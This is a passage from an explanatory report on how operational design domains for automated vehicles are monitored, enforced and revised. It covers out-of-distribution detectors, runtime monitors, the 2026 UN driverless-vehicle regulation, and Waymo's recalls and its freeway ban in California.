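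An OOD detector compares inputs with the training data while the car is driving, so it could flag the rare sign even if no test included it. It will tend to miss the badly learned sign, because that sign is familiar from the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe "wrappers", separate algorithms around the main model, which engineers can tailor to catch familiar inputs that lead to wrong answers. A "filter", which is built into the model itself, needs less computation, but its performance depends on the model it is supposed to check.

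Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat "out-of-distribution" and "unsafe" as the same thing. For instance, Mallak and Maalouf's strongest driving model performed well in snow on rural roads by day, although its training data contained no snow.

The opposite case is harder to handle. An object can be something entirely different from the training examples and still share their shapes and textures, as a painted bus does. Detectors that learn these features have little to distinguish it by, and Hodge and colleagues list these near cases as an open problem. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle differences also tends to make it react to harmless noise.

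### What the car has to sense

A condition in the ODD document limits the car's operation only if the car can tell whether the condition holds. The car may use a sensor, a map, a message from outside or its own state, but it has to find out early enough to leave the ODD safely, and with a known error rate. For example, the table of attributes for the valet-parking system separates starlight from an overcast night at 0.0001 lux. This limit is easy to understand, but an ordinary car would struggle to measure it, especially with its headlights on.

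*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out what a manufacturer would have to show, taking automated trucks that drive between freight hubs as its example. The truck must classify the attribute values correctly, recognise from them that it is leaving the ODD, and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The paper proposes tracking an indicator of correct classification in service, such as the false negative rate for snowfall, which is the share of snowfalls the truck fails to detect.

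Errors at each step add up. If the truck detects 95% of heavy snowfalls, compares the conditions correctly 99.9% of the time and completes 99% of its manoeuvres, it handles 94% of these exits, provided the errors are independent. A truck that meets 50 heavy snowfalls a year would then mishandle about three. Most of these failures come from missing the snow, so a better manoeuvre would hardly help.

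Where the car can't measure the real cause, engineers can look for signs of it. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* describes how to learn a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of the car's observations, whether the system is about to leave its ODD. Engineers test the monitor against the system, find cases where its prediction is wrong, and use these counterexamples to correct it. For black ice, the observations might be temperature, humidity and small wheel slips. But if two drives produce the same observations and only one ends badly, no monitor that relies only on those observations can distinguish them.

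### Four strategies for staying inside

Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation of an Automated Driving System*, start from the safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe enough. The ODD limits what this argument has to cover, so the argument fails if the car can wander out. They propose four generic strategies to prevent that, which Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish research project behind the paper, summarises:

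1. **Build the limit into the feature.** If the ODD ends at 60 km/h, engineers can program the system never to drive faster. Nothing has to watch for the condition during the trip.
2. **Check before accepting the mission.** The system takes control only if the condition holds at the start. This could suit something that won't change on the way, such as whether the car is towing a trailer.
3. **Define the condition statically.** An approved list of roads would be an example, with the car's position showing whether it is on one of them.
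4. **Measure during the trip.** Rain, fog and other changing conditions need sensors.

The strategies differ greatly in how much can go wrong. A speed limit in the software works without anyone having to recognise a condition. A check at the start fails if the condition changes later, and a static definition fails when the world changes, for instance when roadworks move the lanes. Measuring is subject to all the detection errors above. Engineers drawing a boundary therefore have a reason to prefer attributes that the first three strategies can handle, even if a measured attribute would describe the failures slightly better.

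Measuring is also of little use unless the car can respond. In Warg's example of a truck on a motorway, the system first tries to hand control to the user, and if that fails it slows to a stop in its lane. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of such end states, because a car with a failed camera may not be able to reach the same stopping place as a fully working car. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and trigger reduced operation before normal performance becomes unsafe.

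All four strategies need a named condition. If nobody knows that murals matter, nobody can build in a limit on murals, check for them or measure them. Excluding places can still help, because engineers can rule out a street where the car keeps failing even if they don't know why it fails.

### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it checks | Can it catch an unlisted cause? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
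| Geofence | Position on a map | Only if the cause stays in a known place | The map is out of date |
| Attribute check | Rain, light, road type and other listed conditions | No | The car misreads an attribute |
| OOD detector | Whether the input resembles the training data | Yes, if the input looks unfamiliar | Alarms on harmless novelty, misses near cases |
| Uncertainty estimate | How firmly the model favours its answer | Yes, if errors come with low confidence | The model is confidently wrong |

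A geofence, which keeps the car within a stated area, is the easiest of these to verify, but it doesn't account for the weather there. Attribute checks have become more flexible. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which connect images with text, to describe driving scenes by attributes from ISO 34503 and some extra concepts. The models do this zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of the task, so engineers could add an attribute by describing it in words, though they would still have to think of it first.

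A learned checker may also make the same mistakes as the driving model. If both were trained on similar images, both may mistake a mural for a bus. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves learned out-of-distribution detectors out of its method because each would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. The same objection applies to a vision-language model that checks for rain, but much less to a mechanical rain sensor.

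The simplest uncertainty estimate is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class. If the most likely class is "bus" at only 55%, the car treats the classification as possibly wrong. In their review, Hodge and colleagues report a comparison of several uncertainty scores in which this one did best overall, though none was best for every model and dataset. Another approach is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. According to the review, this and similar approximations are not good enough for most safety-critical uses while a system is running.

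Error rates for detectors on real roads are hard to find. In 2025, Hodge and colleagues found only limited work on verifying out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in safety-critical domains, and they note that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the tester picks. They report that a model connecting images and text recognised unfamiliar examples that resembled familiar ones with over 90% accuracy, but it was given the names of the unfamiliar classes, which a car on the road wouldn't have. They also report a study of 20 detection algorithms that showed a clear drop in performance when the training labels were unreliable. Many of the algorithms couldn't distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

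Even 90% would be far too low for a monitor that acts on single images. Suppose a camera supplies ten images a second and one in a thousand is unfamiliar. A detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 10% of familiar ones would raise about 32 correct alarms and 3,600 false ones in an hour.

Engineers can require five alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would leave about one false alarm every three hours. But successive images are nearly identical, so a detector that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next, and false alarms would be more frequent. The rule also misses things that appear briefly. Even if errors were independent, an object in view for half a second would have only a 59% chance of producing five correct alarms in a row. Ryan and McDermid raise the underlying question of whether a system can tolerate brief, or even fairly frequent, departures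 from the model's real domain.

Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the requirement in numbers from the start, as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. They add that being right 99% of the time doesn't make a system safe, because the other 1% can cause a serious accident.

### Sun's monitor and its successors

Sun had already tried to combine several kinds of evidence in 2022. Sun expected a fixed boundary to cause needless alarms because it does not reflect how probable the conditions are, and therefore turned the test results into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. The network uses the variables the car observes to calculate the probabilities of the others, including the probability that the car is outside its ODD.

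One version compares the lane markings and landmarks that the car detects with those on a detailed map. Sun tried the monitor in simulation and on data from real operation. An invented example shows how the map helps. Suppose the car is 70% sure that the rain at sunset is medium and 30% sure that it is heavy. CAL's violation rates in those cells were 3% and 9%, which gives a weighted average of 4.8%. Take this as the chance that perception is failing. Suppose also that the detected lane disagrees with the map 80% of the time when perception is failing and 5% of the time when it isn't. If the two now disagree, the chance of a failure becomes

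(0.048 × 0.80) / (0.048 × 0.80 + 0.952 × 0.05) ≈ 45%.

The comparison with the map doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Worn paint, a low sun or a confusing mural would each produce a mismatch if it led the car to put the lane in the wrong place. This makes the comparison more useful than a finer table of rain and light when attributes are missing from the list. It gives no warning about a pedestrian the car has failed to see, because pedestrians aren't on the map.

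The 2025 Bayesian network for valet parking includes uncertainty about the model and its training data alongside the measured conditions. It calculates both the expected performance and the uncertainty of that estimate. But its links between conditions and failures come from a hazard analysis done by people. If they left something out, the network can give high confidence in a situation where that isn't justified.

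### How far a monitor can repair the boundary

Suppose 2% of the driving inside an ODD takes place in conditions where the system doesn't meet the acceptance criterion. A monitor that catches 90% of this driving in time reduces it to 0.2% of all driving in the ODD. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 5% of the acceptable driving, it interrupts another 4.9% of the total, and nearly three quarters of its interventions are unnecessary.

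The 90% detection rate is doubtful. If half of the bad driving involves inputs that look familiar, and the monitor catches only 10% of that half but 90% of the rest, bad driving falls from 2% to 1% of all driving. That is a reduction of half, whereas the average detection rate on an easier test set might have suggested a reduction of nine tenths. Engineers are also least likely to have found the failures involving familiar-looking inputs during testing, because nobody recognised their cause.

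A monitor helps less when the boundary is too conservative, because the system is switched off outside the ODD and there is nothing to monitor. The absence of OOD detections in new conditions is weak evidence for adding them to the ODD, since the system can drive badly on familiar-looking input, as the badly learned traffic sign shows.

The team can test the driver and the monitor as one system, counting a run as a violation only if the monitor fails to get the car out in time. This requires new runs, separate from the failures used to tune the monitor, and the team has to repeat them after every retraining. For CAL's lane following in medium rain at night, a monitor that caught nine in ten violations early enough would cut the rate from 12% to 1.2%, within Sun's limit on violations. The car would also hand over control in about one run in nine, not counting false alarms.

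## How are boundaries drawn and changed for vehicles on public roads?

An operator also has to defend its boundary to the authorities. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first UN rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

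### What manufacturers must declare and prove

WP.29 worked on a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation on approving cars, buses and lorries with an ADS. The UN Regulation is numbered 185 in the amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these documents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the global regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, validate the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release.

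Manufacturers must describe the ODD, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the March draft. They must also validate the system across the whole ODD and show that it is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

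None of these accounts mentions a required method for finding the boundary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer can apparently expand from tested conditions, exclude conditions where failures cluster, or do both, as long as it can defend the resulting boundary.

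Comparison with a human driver changes the acceptance criterion, because people also drive worse in bad conditions. If h(x) is the careful driver's violation rate in conditions x, the acceptable set becomes

A = { x in X : r(x) ≤ h(x) }.

Suppose a careful driver makes 1 serious error per 100,000 km on dry roads and 4 in heavy rain, while the system makes 1.2 and 2. If the system must make no more errors than the driver, it passes in heavy rain and fails on dry roads, even though it makes fewer errors on dry roads than in rain. If 90% of the driving is on dry roads, the driver averages 1.30 errors and the system 1.28, so the system passes an overall comparison despite failing in the conditions where it drives most. A regulator has to decide whether to compare the two overall or condition by condition.

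In the United States, several authorities share responsibility for regulating automated vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless operation, and the California Public Utilities Commission sets the criteria for charging passengers (CPUC, 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees safety recalls nationwide.

California tightened its rules in 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter criteria for showing that a vehicle is ready, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting. It also describes temporary no-entry zones for public safety incidents, which vehicles already inside must leave.

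A permit therefore adds a second boundary, and a car may drive only where both its ODD and its permit allow. If the DMV enlarges a permitted area, the system hasn't necessarily improved, since the car may already have been able to drive there.

### From city streets to freeways

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has enlarged its domain by area and by type of road. It had tested on California freeways since at least August 2024 and began offering passenger trips on them in November 2025, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips* (2026), which cites The Verge. CBS News reported that the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in Southern California, which had been mainly the city of Los Angeles.

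| Date | Change in Waymo's domain |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Passenger rides begin on California freeways |
| April 2026 | Waymo restricts freeway driving after cars enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 2026 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again after similar events in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| From 25 June 2026 | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| August 2026 | Waymo expands its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego |
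| 11 November 2026 | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports the August expansion. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November, Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas but offered freeway rides in only five.

At this scale, the domain seems to have expanded from tested conditions outward, because each new area or road type was added only after a decision to admit it. In California, at least 15 months passed between the first freeway tests and the first freeway passengers, but these dates don't show which results Waymo required before it carried passengers there.

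Waymo claims, according to Potter, 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers across all its rider-only miles. This overall figure is weak evidence about safety in any rare condition. If construction zones made up one in 10,000 of those miles, a crash rate there 100 times higher than elsewhere would raise the overall rate by only about 1%.

### Buses, floods and construction zones

Three Waymo recalls followed failures by its cars inside their operational design domain. Waymo described them to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones. Waymo owns all the cars, so it carried out the recalls by changing their software or where they could drive, without contacting any owners.

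| | School buses | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events behind the recall | 12 citations, plus an earlier event without one | 1 | 13 entries listed, plus "other events" |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Response | Software repair | Exclusion of some times and places, with a final remedy still to come | Freeway restrictions, then software repair |
| What happened later | Cars kept passing stopped buses | Cars drove into flood water in Atlanta a month later | Three cars entered a freeway closure in November |

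#### School buses

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November, Waymo changed the software to prioritize staying stopped for school buses.

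NHTSA had opened its own investigation in October after a media report of a single incident (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while the district's buses were running, but told CBS News that the company had refused (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo said when it announced the recall that its software fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

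The district asked for an exclusion by time of day. If buses run for four hours a day on 180 days a year, the exclusion would have removed 720 hours, or about 8% of the year. Most driving in those hours happens nowhere near a bus, so the exclusion would have understated what the car could do. But it would have been easy to enforce, because it depended on the time rather than on recognising a bus.

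Illegal passes continued after the repair. By late January the Austin district had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

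At least one later pass had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

The drive took place in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road, so a grid that sorts drives by rain and light would have put it in the easiest cell. The preliminary findings also suggest that the system under test must include the remote worker, because a team that tested only the software would have counted the car's stop as a success.

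Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer has said that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and that may well be true in Austin. The UN comparison is stricter because it is with a competent and careful driver, who would have waited.

#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed but kept going, and the water swept it into a creek. The same day, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions that carry a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes.

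This is the clearest case of cutting inward in the three filings. Waymo changed the boundary after a single failure, which DBSCAN would have labelled as noise. It probably didn't wait for more failures because this one was serious and the conditions were fairly easy to exclude.

The first restriction did not keep Waymo's cars out of flood water. In May, some drove into it in Atlanta, and at least one stalled with the water near its headlights, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The videos can't show whether Waymo had left those streets open to its cars or its controls had failed to close them. Waymo then suspended service in six cities, including Atlanta, Houston and Dallas.

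Waymo's exclusions, which in April had covered certain roads at certain times, had widened further by November. It suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026)), and again from 23 November, before forecast storms had arrived (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)).

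Waymo told AccuWeather that its cars can drive in heavy rain, so these suspensions exclude many conditions the cars can handle. The company might accept that because closing only the roads most likely to flood could still leave cars at risk of meeting floods elsewhere. As a rough calculation, if a storm floods 2% of a city's road segments and Waymo closes the 10% most likely to flood, which include nine tenths of the flooded ones, about 0.2% of the open segments are flooded. A trip over 50 open segments then has about a one in ten chance of including at least one flooded segment, assuming the floods are independent of each other. Such a narrow exclusion would be safe only if the car could reliably recognise deep water.

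#### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

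The single attribute "construction zone" therefore covers at least two problems. A car whose map shows a ramp closure may still drive between cones in the next lane. This could explain why the changes made after Phoenix didn't prevent the Bay Area events, though this explanation isn't in the filing.

The number 13 also overstates how many different situations Waymo had learned from. The listed entries all date from three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so several entries at one site are closer to one independent failure than to several.

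Waymo stopped its cars from driving on whole freeways even though the failures were in construction zones. If a car fails because it doesn't recognise a zone, the rule "do not drive in construction zones" won't keep it out. Waymo can put planned zones on its maps, and it has made changes to identify them better, but a crew can also close a lane at short notice. The freeway is the smallest region that contains all the zones and that the car can reliably avoid.

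In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise the zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Its filing dates the start of the return to freeways to 25 June, while Engadget puts the return in July. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

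The DMV responded on 11 November by barring driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then restricted its commercial freeway rides in all its other markets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It continued to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

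To return to freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The evidence therefore has to cover traffic control by the police, though Waymo's June repair focused mainly on construction zones.

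### Two defaults in the same domain

Neither Waymo's filings nor the DMV's published statements give a general rule for admitting or excluding a condition, so the method has to be inferred from what Waymo and the DMV did. Waymo seems to have excluded each new city or road type until somebody decided to admit it, then allowed many conditions within it until a failure led to their exclusion.

When Waymo added freeways to its operational design domain, for example, it also added freeway construction zones, much as naming a zone in ISO's format includes everything inside it. Waymo may have tested many construction zones beforehand. The entries in April and May show only that its evidence didn't cover every kind of closure its cars would meet.

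The default can also change for the same road. Before November, California freeways were open to Waymo's cars unless a problem led to a restriction. Now they are closed until Waymo provides evidence of a repair, so the burden of proof is back on Waymo, as in the inside-out method.

One flood led to an exclusion on the same day, while a dozen citations around school buses led to a repair but no exclusion, so the number of failures doesn't explain the different responses. The severity of the failures and the rides lost to an exclusion seem more important. Flooding can destroy a car, while the school bus events had caused no collisions. The company loses rides to a flood exclusion only in bad weather, but under Austin's proposal it would have lost rides every school day.

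The exclusions also depend on what the operator can enforce. Waymo and the DMV could apply limits on freeways and rain without relying on the judgement that had failed, because roads are on the map and rain is in the forecast. They used these limits even though nobody had found that Waymo's cars drive badly on every freeway or in every rainstorm.

### What to test again after a change

When an ODD grows, engineers have to determine which parts of their earlier safety work still apply. Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes three situations: enlarging a small initial domain, moving a system to another region (such as from Japan to Europe), and moving it into a different field (such as from a warehouse onto public roads).

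In this method, engineers first describe the old and new environments in comparable terms and link each element to the hazard analyses and safety requirements that depend on it. An algorithm then compares the environments and lists the elements and requirements that need attention. Shared concepts help with the comparison. For instance, "Humans at Risk" could cover both warehouse workers and pedestrians, so engineers can find a requirement written for one when the other appears.

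In construction zones, for example, such a link could connect a car's speed to the distance at which it must recognise cones. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², stopping takes 24 metres from 50 km/h and 106 metres from 105 km/h. A requirement to recognise cones 30 metres ahead would therefore be enough on city streets but far too short on a freeway. The link would mark that requirement for review if freeways were added, when an engineer might otherwise assume that a car that already meets cones in the city can handle them there too.

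The algorithm can follow only links that someone has made. Fraunhofer IESE's article, which also advertises the institute's services, gives no figures for how much work the method saves or how many affected requirements it misses. In *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) address a related problem for automated trains. They maintain the ODD during development and collect evidence that it is sufficiently complete and consistent.

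The amount of testing needed depends on whether the domain or the system has changed. A hypothetical ODD with four road types, three kinds of light and five kinds of weather has 60 cells. At the 606 runs per cell calculated earlier for a 5% limit, a full test takes 36,360 runs. Adding freeways adds 15 cells, which require 9,090 more runs. If the software is the same, the results for the old cells still hold in the old area.

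They may not hold in a new city, as in the earlier example of a service that expanded into a district with more murals. The team should therefore sample the old cells again on local roads.

A software update can change the violation rate in all 75 cells, and testing them all would take 45,450 runs. The school bus fault shows why testing only the changed part isn't enough. Waymo had changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, but the error appeared in an existing feature for yielding to priority vehicles. Fraunhofer's method compares environments, and the environment hadn't changed, so to catch this kind of fault engineers would also need links between software components, from prediction to yielding and from yielding to school buses.

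Releasing software gradually can still miss a rare fault. Waymo's cars meet "thousands" of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week over the eight weeks from the first known event to the end of the repair, 12 citations correspond to about one in 1,300 encounters. A trial with 5% of the fleet for three weeks would then have included 300 encounters and had a 20% chance of showing the fault. Citations miss some events, so the chance would probably have been higher. The dates in the filing are consistent with a gradual release missing the fault. Waymo released the software on 20 August, deployed it broadly in mid-September, and dates the first known event to 22 September.

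Rerunning the 13 construction zone entries isn't enough to verify a repair, because it would test only the few sites where they occurred. By the bound used earlier for cells without violations, the cars would have to pass 59 different zones without a wrong entry to show with 95% confidence that they wrongly enter fewer than 5% of construction zones. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 zones, and sending many cars past the same zone would count as testing only one.
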